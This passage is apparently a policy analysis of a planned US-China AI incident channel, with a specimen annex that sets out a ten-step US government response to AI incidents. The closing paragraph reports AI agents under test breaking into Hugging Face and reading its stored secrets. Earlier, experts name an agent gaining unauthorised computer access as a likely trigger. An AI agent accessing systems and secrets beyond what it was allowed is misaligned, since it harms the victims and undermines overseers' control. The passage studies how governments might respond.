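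VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reported several experts' views on when the two governments might use the channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold would allow earlier warnings but produce many more calls. The governments could use his threshold for contact between technical staff and involve senior officials only in cases that meet Chan's.

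Triolo also said that each government would first need a domestic system requiring companies to report serious incidents. Otherwise, Washington could learn from Beijing about an American AI agent in a Chinese network. Both governments may hesitate to reveal what their most advanced models can do, and Triolo thought the channel's survival would depend on how well they protected sensitive information.

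A government may not answer a call even when the line works. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A channel run by technical staff who speak every week might be more reliable, because the staff would already know each other and a routine call would carry less political meaning.

On 10 November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the American and Chinese governments were beginning talks on the risks of advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Two days later, they were still developing the channel, which would cover serious incidents involving either country's models (EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026)). It is unclear whether the formal round of talks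 due that month took place. An American plan should name the channel but not depend on it.

### A specimen annex

The table shows what an AI annex to the US cyber plan could look like and is not an official text. Deadlines run from the first report to the government unless otherwise noted.

| Step | Decision | Who makes it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Report | Are outsiders in danger now, or likely to be within days? | The developer or victim, who calls one number shared by CISA and the FBI | 4 hours after first suspecting it |
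| 2. Start | Does the report describe a cyber incident, a control incident or a dangerous capability? | CISA's duty officer, who starts the response if in doubt | 1 hour |
| 3. Lead | Does CISA lead, or the health department because the danger is biological? | CISA's duty officer; a named White House official settles disputes | 1 hour |
| 4. Identify | Whose model is responsible? | Every frontier developer checks its records against the victim's evidence | 12 hours |
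| 5. Stop | Which agents must stop, or which release must wait? | The developer's named executive; the White House official calls the chief executive if the company refuses | 2 hours after identification |
| 6. Warn | Who else is at risk, and what should they do? | CISA or the health department, without waiting for attribution | 4 hours |
| 7. Preserve | Which logs, transcripts and weights must the developer keep? | The FBI, with advice from CAISSI | 2 hours after identification |
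| 8. Rate | How bad is the damage, and how much worse could it get? | The Cyber Response Group, with a forecast from CAISSI | 12 hours, then every 3 days |
| 9. Tell other countries | Which governments need a warning? | CISA through national CERTs; the White House for China | 6 hours |
| 10. Restart | Is it safe to resume? | The developer's senior leaders, after CAISSI has checked the repairs | No earlier than 72 hours after the stop |

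Developers would have to accept steps 4, 5, 7 and 10 in a signed agreement, because no federal law clearly imposes them. In case D, the developer already knows which model is responsible, so step 4 is unnecessary and the deadlines in steps 5 and 7 start from the report.

The annex might have limited the July 2026 attack, but it would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, which was over before the company disclosed it. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement by 16 July, so step 4 would have required OpenAI to check its records by 17 July at the latest, three days before it identified its agents. If the check had succeeded and OpenAI had stopped its tests, the agents there might never have read the company's stored secrets on 19 July.
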